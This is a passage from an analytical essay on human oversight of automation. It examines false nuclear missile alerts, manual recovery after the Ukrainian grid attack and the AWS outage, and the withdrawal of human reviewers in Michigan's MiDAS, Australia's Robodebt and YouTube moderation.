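Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. If the officers had believed the display, the next step would have been a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles can take less. The president would have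 had to decide how to respond in the time that remained.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that test software had put the false attack on the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. Brown took comfort in people's ability to override the computer. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

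### Random 2s in June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s at random.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. It did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also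 showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The officers' reasons were that the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real launch, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Ending the alert took about half an hour. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that conference automatically set off preparations elsewhere, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

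Engineers then installed a program to recognize the error if it recurred. It recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the program did not identify it immediately. The bomber crews started their engines again, and officers again rejected the warning within minutes, outperforming the automatic check written for that fault.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. Five years later GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, testified that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since starting a bomber's engines is far short of attacking. The worry was that Soviet officers might see the US alert and raise their own, and when journalists asked about this, a US defense official could not promise that they wouldn't. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the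 political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarm might have provoked a stronger reaction during a crisis or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the Soviet center that received data from the early-warning satellites. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that a satellite had mistaken sunlight for missiles. The satellite watched the US missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

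Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. He had good reason to distrust it, because only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). The system had formally entered service only in 1982, and its problems continued after that.

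According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint of the earlier article with quotations from Petrov, he took less than five minutes to decide that the warning was false, and he was largely guessing. The lack of any detection by ground radars, which many accounts mention, can have played little part in his first judgment. The radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so they could not have detected a real attack until roughly 15 minutes after launch and could only confirm his guess later. Petrov told reporters that he did not relax until the missiles should already have landed.

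### Would anyone have launched?

The case for Petrov's importance begins with his center's job of validating satellite warnings. The officers above him had less time than he did and no better view of the satellite data. Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise would be cover for an attack. Petrov believed nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported the strike as real. In the strongest version of the case, from the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning to commanders who would then have approved a counterstrike.

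Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the article on the clouds, thinks this version is wrong. He agrees that Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but argues that at least three levels of command stood above him: the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. The alarm went to them automatically, and they would have had further chances to recognize it as false. The radars would also have had time to detect any missiles.

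Podvig's main argument is that Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with the missiles that survived. Americans tend to assume that the Soviet Union, like the United States, was prepared to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. In the 1980s Soviet planners were working towards launching while an attack was still under way, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this view, an alarm, even if believed, could have led at most to a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order.

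If Podvig is right about the strategy, the absence of explosions would have prevented a launch whatever Petrov reported, so Petrov did not prevent a nuclear war on his own. But this account of Soviet plans is hard to verify because the Soviet system was closed, and the 2000 article that Podvig co-wrote described the launch arrangements of that time as unclear. The number of command levels doesn't settle the matter either. Senior officers could easily have trusted an alarm more because the satellite center had confirmed it, and then their checks would not have been independent of Petrov's.

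A preliminary command, which would have opened the chain of command for a launch order, would have been dangerous too. Chatham House, the London policy institute, credits Petrov with preventing that step. This seems the most defensible claim for him. He probably stopped an escalation early, when the two governments were badly placed to handle one, though the chance that it would have ended in war was likely small and is impossible to calculate. Accounts differ even on the basic facts. In some, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, while in one published by the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify them at all.

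### What the officers knew

Petrov had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which the software that classified the satellite data lacked, and he knew how much to trust his equipment. The officers on duty in June 1980 knew the order in which real warnings should arrive, and they could telephone other command posts to compare what their screens showed.

Engineers could automate some of this checking. After June 1980 NORAD added checks that each message matched the data behind it, and a display that let its staff see what it was sending to others, which they previously could not. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. From 1984 the Soviet Union kept an extra satellite in a different orbit, so that sunlight would be unlikely to cause false detections in both views at once. These changes lowered the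 rate of dangerous faults and made people better at catching the rest, but GAO found in 1985 that NORAD was still issuing false reports.

Petrov's rule that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles is harder to hand over to a computer. If the computer followed it strictly, an attacker who knew the rule would know how many missiles to send first without being believed. The rule would also have failed in November 1979, when the false warning showed an enormous attack. It was reasonable for its time, and the Soviet system's planners seem to have shared the assumption that a real attack would be large, since Podvig notes that they wanted the system mainly to detect a massive strike. The rule was useful on the night of Petrov's alarm because he judged that it fitted the situation.

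### Three catches are not a catch rate

Officers rejected all three of these alarms, but three cases are too few to show how often they would reject others. Even if officers had only a 37 per cent chance of catching each dangerous false alarm, they would catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Hart and Goldwater count 147 American conferences called between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess a possible threat to North America. Only four possible threats in those 18 months led to the next level of conference, and none reached the president's level. If all 147 conferences had been independent tests with a dangerous false alarm, catching every one would suggest a catch rate of at least 98 per cent. But most of the conferences were probably not such tests. One of the four threats that went further began with real Soviet missiles, launched for training. Even a 98 per cent catch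 rate would let through about three of the next 147 dangerous false alarms, which is far too many if any of them could start a war.

The officers' record also calls for caution because every alarm they faced was false. Someone who disbelieved every alarm would have the same perfect record as someone with good judgment, and only a real attack would reveal the difference. Brown warned Carter in 1980 that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. The senators also asked whether the controllers could have handled an actual attack that began with stray data.

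We can't fill in the formula from the opening section for missile warning, because we don't know how many false warnings would have led to a launch if everyone had believed them, and we have no good estimate of how often officers would fail. A small residual risk may be tolerable for accidents that kill a few hundred people, but with missile warnings, a probability too small to show up in decades of records could still matter more than everything else in the calculation.

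### Human control of the launch decision

Governments have since promised to keep people in charge of using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. The US defense authorization act for 2025, signed the following month, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them.

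The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that might prompt it. A government could let software interpret the sensor data, give its leader a single conclusion and a few minutes to act, and still keep that promise. The 2022 wording also covers steps before the decision, but it does not specify what an officer's involvement must include. The officer might examine the sensor data and be free to reject the computer's conclusion, or might only press a button to forward it.

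In 1979 and 1980, the officers identified both false alarms by comparing the processed warnings with direct sensor data. None of the three commitments explicitly requires a government to preserve the ability to make this comparison. A president who received only the processed assessment would still control the launch decision but would have to trust the warning.

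## Restoring power grids, factories and cloud services by hand

Pilots and missile officers are useful mainly when they act before a fault does damage. Operators of power grids and data centers often start work after an outage has begun, when they can only affect how long it lasts.

The catch rate c leaves this work out, and by that measure most of the operators below caught nothing. But the harm from an outage also depends on its length:

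harm from an outage ≈ customers cut off × hours until service returns

A long outage can do more harm than many short ones adding up to the same number of hours. A hospital with a generator, for example, can manage six hours without the grid much more easily than six weeks. If narrow systems have caused no catastrophe, one reason may be that people ended their failures quickly.

### Ukraine, December 2015

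At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, staff at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves. Intruders had taken over the control systems and were opening circuit breakers at one substation after another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how operators could only watch because the intruders had changed the operators' passwords.

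The main public investigation is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information. They counted at least 27 disconnected substations and judged that the real number was probably higher. Lee and Conway, two of the report's three authors, now put it at more than 50 in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*. The US government attributes the attack to Russia.

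The attackers also tried to prolong the outage. They disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, erased workstations and cut the backup power to a control center. Even if operators had regained the control room, they could not have controlled many of the breakers from there.

So the companies sent crews to the substations. According to the energy trade publication E&E News, the crews closed the breakers using manual controls that remained from Soviet times. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". One distributor reported a three-hour outage, and power was back everywhere within about six hours.

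The outage amounted to at most about 1.35 million customer-hours without power (225,000 customers × 6 hours). One more day would have added 5.4 million, making the outage five times as large by this measure. Although the attack succeeded, the crews may well have prevented most of the harm it could have done.

They also had some luck. Late December is usually very cold in Ukraine, but that day temperatures in much of the country rose above 10 °C. People in the affected areas were used to power cuts, and hospitals had generators. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low because a small share of Ukraine's customers lost power for a few hours.

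The companies restored power before they restored their automation. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with the companies, reported that all three were still running under constraints after power returned. Lee and Conway say the companies went without their automation for almost a year. Working by hand for that long is arguably a harder test than the first six hours, because a company can call everyone in for one night but needs enough trained people to keep going for months.

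Lee and Conway attribute the six-hour recovery largely to operators who "still knew how to run things manually", and think people misread it as a success for cyberdefense. These operators had dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment for years, and restoring power after a hostile takeover took much the same skills. Frequent failures had kept their manual skills from fading, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

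### What a more automated grid would lack

In a January 2016 post, *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to recover by hand, as the Ukrainian distributors had. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, formerly of US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told the magazine FCW (2016) that a fully digitized control system might not be able to run in a degraded mode at all. SANS and E-ISAC found nothing in the attack that would work only in Ukraine, though they expected its effects to differ from country to country. They also thought the three distributors were attractive targets because their automation allowed someone to open breakers remotely at many substations.

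Automation let the attackers open the Ukrainian companies' breakers remotely, and with more of it the companies might have had no way to close them by hand. Lee has argued that the American grid would be harder to take down than Ukraine's but perhaps easier to keep down, because American crews have less experience restoring power by hand.

Manual control is also easier to maintain for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states, Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News. If 50 crews each need an hour per substation, they can restore 50 substations in an hour, but 500 would take them ten hours, plus driving time. Attackers can avoid this limit by automating their work. According to Lee and Conway, the group behind the 2015 attack had a program by 2016 that could do in 45 seconds what had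 taken 20 people 45 minutes.

All of this is expert judgment, and some of the experts have an interest in it, since Lee runs a company that sells security for industrial systems. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power in part of Kyiv for only about an hour. The claim that highly automated grids would recover more slowly is plausible, but the Ukrainian case cannot confirm it because it includes no such grid for comparison, and nobody has timed one recovering from a similar attack.

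The industry was divided over how to respond. In 2015, before the attack, Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues published a paper arguing for simpler, non-programmable controls, and more people, at the most important points of the grid. One of them remembered a man called Fred, who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting whenever someone told him to. At a March 2017 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (2018), Senator Angus King credited Ukraine's recovery to old-fashioned switches and perhaps to places where "old Dimitri with his dog had to go out and pull a switch". King was promoting a bill for a two-year program to test ways of isolating the grid's most critical systems, including with analog equipment. Congress enacted a version of the bill in 2019.

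Others thought this was the wrong lesson. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefense would be "a step backward", and that companies should write and patch their software better. Eric Spiegel, who headed the US arm of the equipment maker Siemens, argued that a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts, though he conceded that it gave attackers more ways in.

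These positions are compatible, because a utility can improve its software and keep a manual switch, provided it also pays for people who can use it. Tom Fanning, the head of the utility Southern Company, was confident that the industry could run by hand because "We used to do it." But workers with that experience retire, so this works only if they train successors.

### Norsk Hydro and the Polish wind farms

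Unlike a grid operator, a manufacturer can choose to stop. Ransomware struck the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, on 19 March 2019, and the company had to choose between stopping and working by hand at many sites at once. It disconnected its network and refused to pay the ransom.

The company's smelters kept producing metal, with more manual work than usual. Its extrusion plants, which press aluminium into shapes for products such as windows and cars, had much more trouble because they could not reach the systems that held their orders and production data. Several stopped for a time. A week after the attack, most of the extrusion business was back to 70 or 80 per cent of normal output, but the unit that makes building systems was still almost at a standstill.

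Some plants kept running by working from paper, and in some places retired employees came in to show their former colleagues how. A company cannot count on its retirees for long, and even with their help manual work was only a partial substitute. The attack cost Hydro roughly $70 million, mostly in its extrusion business, though the loss would presumably have been higher if every affected plant had stood idle.

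An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 had a different result because the equipment needed almost no human operation in the first hours. Attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms, and the grid companies lost their remote connection to them, but the farms kept generating power. An attack on a large heating plant the same day failed to interrupt its supply to nearly half a million customers.

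Wind and solar farms usually have no staff on site, so the manual remedy used in Ukraine would have been slow there. It helped that the farms kept running when they lost contact. Engineers can often decide in advance what a machine does when it loses contact, and a good choice gives repair crews days instead of hours. This works less well when the safe response keeps changing. A farm that keeps generating is harmless on most days, but when the network has too much power, the grid company may need to shut it down.

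### Amazon's empty address record

Unlike the attacks on Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and Poland, the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, was not deliberate. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two copies of the same program, each performing its normal task, together erased an address that much of the company's largest cloud depended on.

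The address belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells to customers and uses for many of its own services. To reach it, a computer looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns numerical addresses. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds machines or removes faulty ones. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, far too many for people to update by hand.

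One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Another program, the Enactor, copies the plan into the directory. Three Enactors run independently, so that the failure of one does no harm. Late in the evening of 19 October, two of them got in each other's way in the cloud region in Northern Virginia:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then began working through the addresses but met unusually long delays.
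2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. At that moment the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check should have prevented this, but it had made that check before the newer plan existed.
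5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The record for DynamoDB's main address was left empty.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The same type of error made the Therac-25 dangerous when a technician typed quickly. Redundancy did not protect against the fault, which could occur only with at least two Enactors running. With the active plan gone, none of the three Enactors could apply another, so the automation could not repair the damage.

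Computers in the region began failing to find DynamoDB at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to the directory by 12.38 a.m. By 1.15 they had temporary fixes that also repaired some of their own tools, which the outage had disrupted. By 2.25 they had restored the records by hand.

The DynamoDB database had been unreachable for less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until the following afternoon. Another AWS program keeps track of the physical servers that run customers' software. Every few minutes it must use DynamoDB to renew a kind of lease on each server. The leases ran out during the outage, and when the database returned, the program tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish. It then queued more attempts and made no progress.

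AWS acknowledges that it had no established procedure for recovering from this failure. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4.14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, and by 5.28 every server had its lease. Later that morning another automatic safeguard made matters worse by taking healthy equipment out of service. New servers had joined before their network connections were ready, which caused the safeguard's checks to wrongly report the equipment as faulty. At 9.36 engineers switched the safeguard off, which returned the equipment to service.

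The effects reached well beyond Amazon. The messaging service Signal, for example, was down for hours, as heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports.

The AWS engineers corrected one record, slowed some programs down, turned others off, and then let the automation resume. Unlike the Ukrainian crews, nobody at AWS could have run the service by hand, even for an hour. The engineers had to understand how the programs affected one another, which is closer to the diagnostic skill that Casner and colleagues found fading in pilots than to closing a breaker. Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. The other changes it announced are mostly better software and tests, such as a limit on how much equipment the faulty safeguard can remove at once.

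Some people blamed the length of the outage on staff cuts. Amazon had eliminated about 27,000 jobs across the company in 2022 and 2023, and it cut more later. Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, argued that the engineers who would have recognized the problem quickly had left. He cited reports of high turnover and the roughly 75 minutes AWS took between announcing a problem and naming the service at fault.

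The evidence that the cuts slowed the recovery is suggestive at best. By AWS's later account, its engineers found the cause within 50 minutes, but neither that figure nor the earlier one means much without a comparable outage from before the cuts. The claim is more plausible for the hours after 2.25 a.m., when engineers had no procedure to follow and experience would have mattered most, though the lack of a procedure would have slowed a larger team too. Showing that the cuts mattered would require evidence about who was on call that night and who used to be, which AWS has not published.

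### Failures that nobody sees

Supporters of automation have a strong reply to all of these cases. They argue that automated recovery deals with most failures faster than people could, and that the failures that need people are memorable because they are rare. AWS says its directory automation can recover from a wide variety of problems. This is surely true, since a service with hundreds of thousands of constantly changing records could not otherwise work. But outsiders cannot count the software's successful recoveries, much as pilots' successes went uncounted in aviation. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers, so a fault that software repairs in two seconds leaves no public trace.

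In a US program that modernized local grids, five utilities installed switches that find a damaged stretch of line, isolate it and send power around it without waiting for a crew. The utilities reported that the switches reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45 per cent, and the total time customers spent without power by up to 51 per cent. These are large gains, but they come from ordinary faults such as fallen trees, not deliberate attempts to defeat the switches.

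Automating most repairs can reduce total outage time even if staff become much slower at the rest. Suppose a system has 1,000 failures a year and people take two hours to repair each one, for a total of 2,000 hours of outage. If automation repairs 990 of them in a minute each, those failures cause 16.5 hours of outage. The remaining ten would have to last about 198 hours each, or more than eight days, before the total was as high as before. Even if staff had lost so much skill that they needed three days for each, the total would be about 737 hours.

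Automation therefore leads to far fewer total hours of outage, and a company that refused it to keep its staff in practice would serve its customers worse. But it replaces the 1,000 short outages with ten three-day ones, which are long enough for generators to run out of fuel and water pumps to stop. If practiced staff could repair those ten failures in three hours each, the total would fall to under 50 hours. In this example, customers are best served by having both automation and practiced staff, and the staff provide nearly all the protection against the worst outages.

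Because software handles isolated failures, those left for people also tend to strike many places at once. US utilities normally lend each other crews after storms, but FCW reports that advisers doubt this would work after a large cyberattack. A utility that feared being attacked next might well keep its crews at home. Robotaxi companies can face a similar shortage, as when a power cut in San Francisco left many cars needing remote help at the same time.

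Such emergencies are hard to practice for. CISA advises companies to rehearse plans that assume their own control system is interfering with their operations. But the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* found that emergency exercises often start with a fully working grid and working communications, neither of which the Ukrainian crews had when they set out in their trucks.

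## Fraud detection and video moderation after the reviewers were withdrawn

The cases so far provide little direct evidence of what happens once human operators are gone, because airlines still fly with pilots and nobody has timed a highly automated power grid recovering from an attack like the one in Ukraine. Office work provides more. In the 2010s the state of Michigan and the Australian government let software accuse benefit claimants with much less checking by staff than before, and in 2020 YouTube sent home some of the people who reviewed the videos its software flagged. An accident in this kind of work is a wrong decision about somebody, such as a demand to repay money they don't owe. Operators prevent it by examining the case before the decision takes effect.

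### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It could take a fraud case from the first suspicion to the collection of a penalty without anyone looking at it. A federal judge described the steps in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion in a lawsuit by five former claimants:

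1. The software compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers had reported for each quarter. If an employer did not give weekly figures, the software divided the total equally among the 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would therefore seem to have earned wages in March.
2. It sent a questionnaire to anyone with a mismatch. This asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had multiple-choice answers, one of which was "I needed the money".
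3. If no reply came within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the person chose certain answers, including the one about needing money, even if they had denied any intent to deceive.
4. It demanded repayment, a penalty of up to four times the overpaid amount, and interest. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

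Under Michigan law, fraud has to be intentional, but MiDAS could not determine intent. Many people also never saw the questionnaire. The software examined claims up to six years old, so some questionnaires went to people's old addresses, and the emails to people who had chosen paperless contact did not mention fraud.

According to the same court's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, CSG, a consulting firm that had advised the agency, wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the result too punitive. Some of that reluctance may have been sound judgment about who had meant to cheat, in which case automation removed some of the agency's ability to catch wrong fraud findings. CSG proposed keeping human review rather than automating the process completely. An examiner would review the software's recommendations, and a manager would have to approve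 any decision that went against one. Even this would have biased the review toward the software, because an examiner could accept a recommendation immediately but would need a manager's approval to reject it.

### The 93 per cent and the 44 per cent

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued, and later reviewed its past cases. The best-known result comes from the first batch, which contained only automated findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), an article in a union newspaper, reports that reviewers rejected 20,965 of these 22,427 findings, or 93 per cent. Later accounts often apply this rate to a larger group of cases. The Wisconsin Law Review, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 determinations.

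The agency published its final count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had penalized someone who did not appeal. Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the software had made by itself, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in cases the software had started and then referred to an investigator. Comparing 85 with 44 is fairer than comparing 93 with 44, because both figures come from the completed review.

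The share of bad findings was roughly half as high when an investigator was involved, but the agency had not assigned cases at random, so the investigators may not explain the whole difference. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the staffed cases included contact with the claimant, but in most of the fraud cases that the US Department of Labor examined, the software had reached its finding because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. The reviewers overturned every finding based on an unreturned questionnaire, whether or not the person had cheated. Part of the 85 per cent therefore reflects a decision not to count a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have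 owed the original sum, but not a penalty of up to four times as much.

It is also hard to tell which cases a person had examined. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its findings might have come from automatic decisions, but in its final review it placed 64 per cent of the cases in that group. In one claimant's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the computer's log showed that the software had completed the last steps within seconds of each other and outside office hours.

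Real involvement by staff did not guarantee a good decision either. Examiners applied the same decision rules as the software. In one case an examiner found fraud and his manager approved the finding, although the questionnaire had gone to an address where the claimant probably no longer lived. She had since given the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but the agency never resent the questionnaire. She later won her appeal.

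Partway through the review, the agency analysed the staffed cases in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviewers had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, and in 72 per cent of those reversals the original decision had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. So about a third of the staffed findings they had checked failed because of averaging. Investigators could do little to protect claimants when they accepted a quarterly average as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular week.

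These problems suggest that the gap overstates what ordinary checking achieved, but the review also understates it by including only cases that ended in a fraud finding. If an investigator looked at a flag and dropped the case, that catch is missing from the count. Suppose the software flags 100 people, 85 of them wrongly, and investigators clear 73 of those 85 and none of the other 15. They have caught 86 per cent of the errors, but 12 of the 27 remaining findings are wrong, so the error rate has only about halved, from 85 to 44 per cent. Error rates among final decisions can therefore hide most of what a reviewer contributes, although Michigan's two groups differed too much for this example to serve as an estimate of what its investigators did.

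The agency said it would refund more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) describes a further $20 million settlement with people the system had wrongly accused, reached nearly nine years after some of them lost their benefits. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had compared its records with tax data for years before it began the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to late 2019. Under the earlier process, the agency selected about 20,000 files a year that had the largest discrepancies and looked most likely to involve an overpayment, according to an account of the official inquiry on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and could require the employer to provide information before the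 agency decided whether a debt existed.

The inquiry was a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how this process changed. The agency now treated the income in tax records as enough to raise a debt, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It told recipients to go online and explain any discrepancy, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software averaged the income over the fortnights in the period, calculated a debt, and could add a 10 per cent penalty. Recipients now had to disprove debts that officers would previously have had to establish.

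Averaging fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits for the other half. If her employer's record covers the whole year, averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 from the agency in each fortnight she was out of work.

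The agency planned to apply this process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the agency aimed to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it had usually made in a year, roughly a fiftyfold increase. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In a statement on the commission's report, the Prime Minister of Australia put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

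Removing the officers was only one of the decisions behind these debts. People had also chosen to use averaging in a way that social security law did not allow, and the software applied that method. An officer ordered to apply it would have produced the same unlawful debts, as Michigan's staffed cases suggest. If the agency had kept the automation but waited for payslips before raising a debt, it would have recovered less money and made far fewer false claims.

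But the decisions to rely on income averaging and to remove the officers were connected. The agency had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real income. While an officer examined each case, this crude method did limited damage because somebody could see when it did not fit. Averaging explains why so many debts were wrong, and the loss of the officers helps explain why nobody stopped them before they reached the recipients. The commission called the removal of human intervention a key factor in what went wrong.

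In January 2017 a whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. This problem differs from complacency and deskilling, because the officers were still employed and apparently knew about the errors but had lost the authority to correct them. Managers also had an early warning. The commission found that a pilot before the main launch implied that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging.

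The checks outside the agency also failed. The commission was dismayed by how little the appeals tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, had done to hinder the scheme. Two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office, and one of them had concealed legal advice from it. Keeping the original officers might have protected many recipients, but the agency's leaders would still not have wanted to hear that the method was unlawful.

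The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government also rehired staff. The minister, Bill Shorten, said it had created thousands of permanent jobs, and InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) quotes him on putting "the 'human' back into human services".

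### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to decide whether they do. The software handles some cases alone, such as spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software each quarter. Figures for how often operators overrule a machine are rarely published, and this one is vague. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos. If "millions" means at least two million, reviewers were clearing at least one flagged video for every three or so that YouTube removed.

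When the pandemic sent reviewers home, YouTube saw two options. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove more videos, many of them without human review, and accept that it would also remove some harmless ones. It chose the second to protect its users, and for violent extremism and child safety it deliberately accepted even lower accuracy. To limit the damage, YouTube usually withheld strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, when nobody had reviewed the video. It also assigned extra resources to appeals.

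YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, then a record. This was almost double the previous quarter's total, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). The increase over the same quarter of 2019 was smaller, since YouTube removed about 9 million videos in that quarter, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter. Appeals nearly doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 per cent.

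The YouTube case is the closest of the three to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control change one thing and leave most others alone. Michigan and Australia automated their checks to pursue more fraud or save money, and they rewrote their procedures at the same time. YouTube's reviewers left because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with how well the software worked or which videos it had flagged. A few weeks earlier, the same company was applying its rules on the same site with more reviewers.

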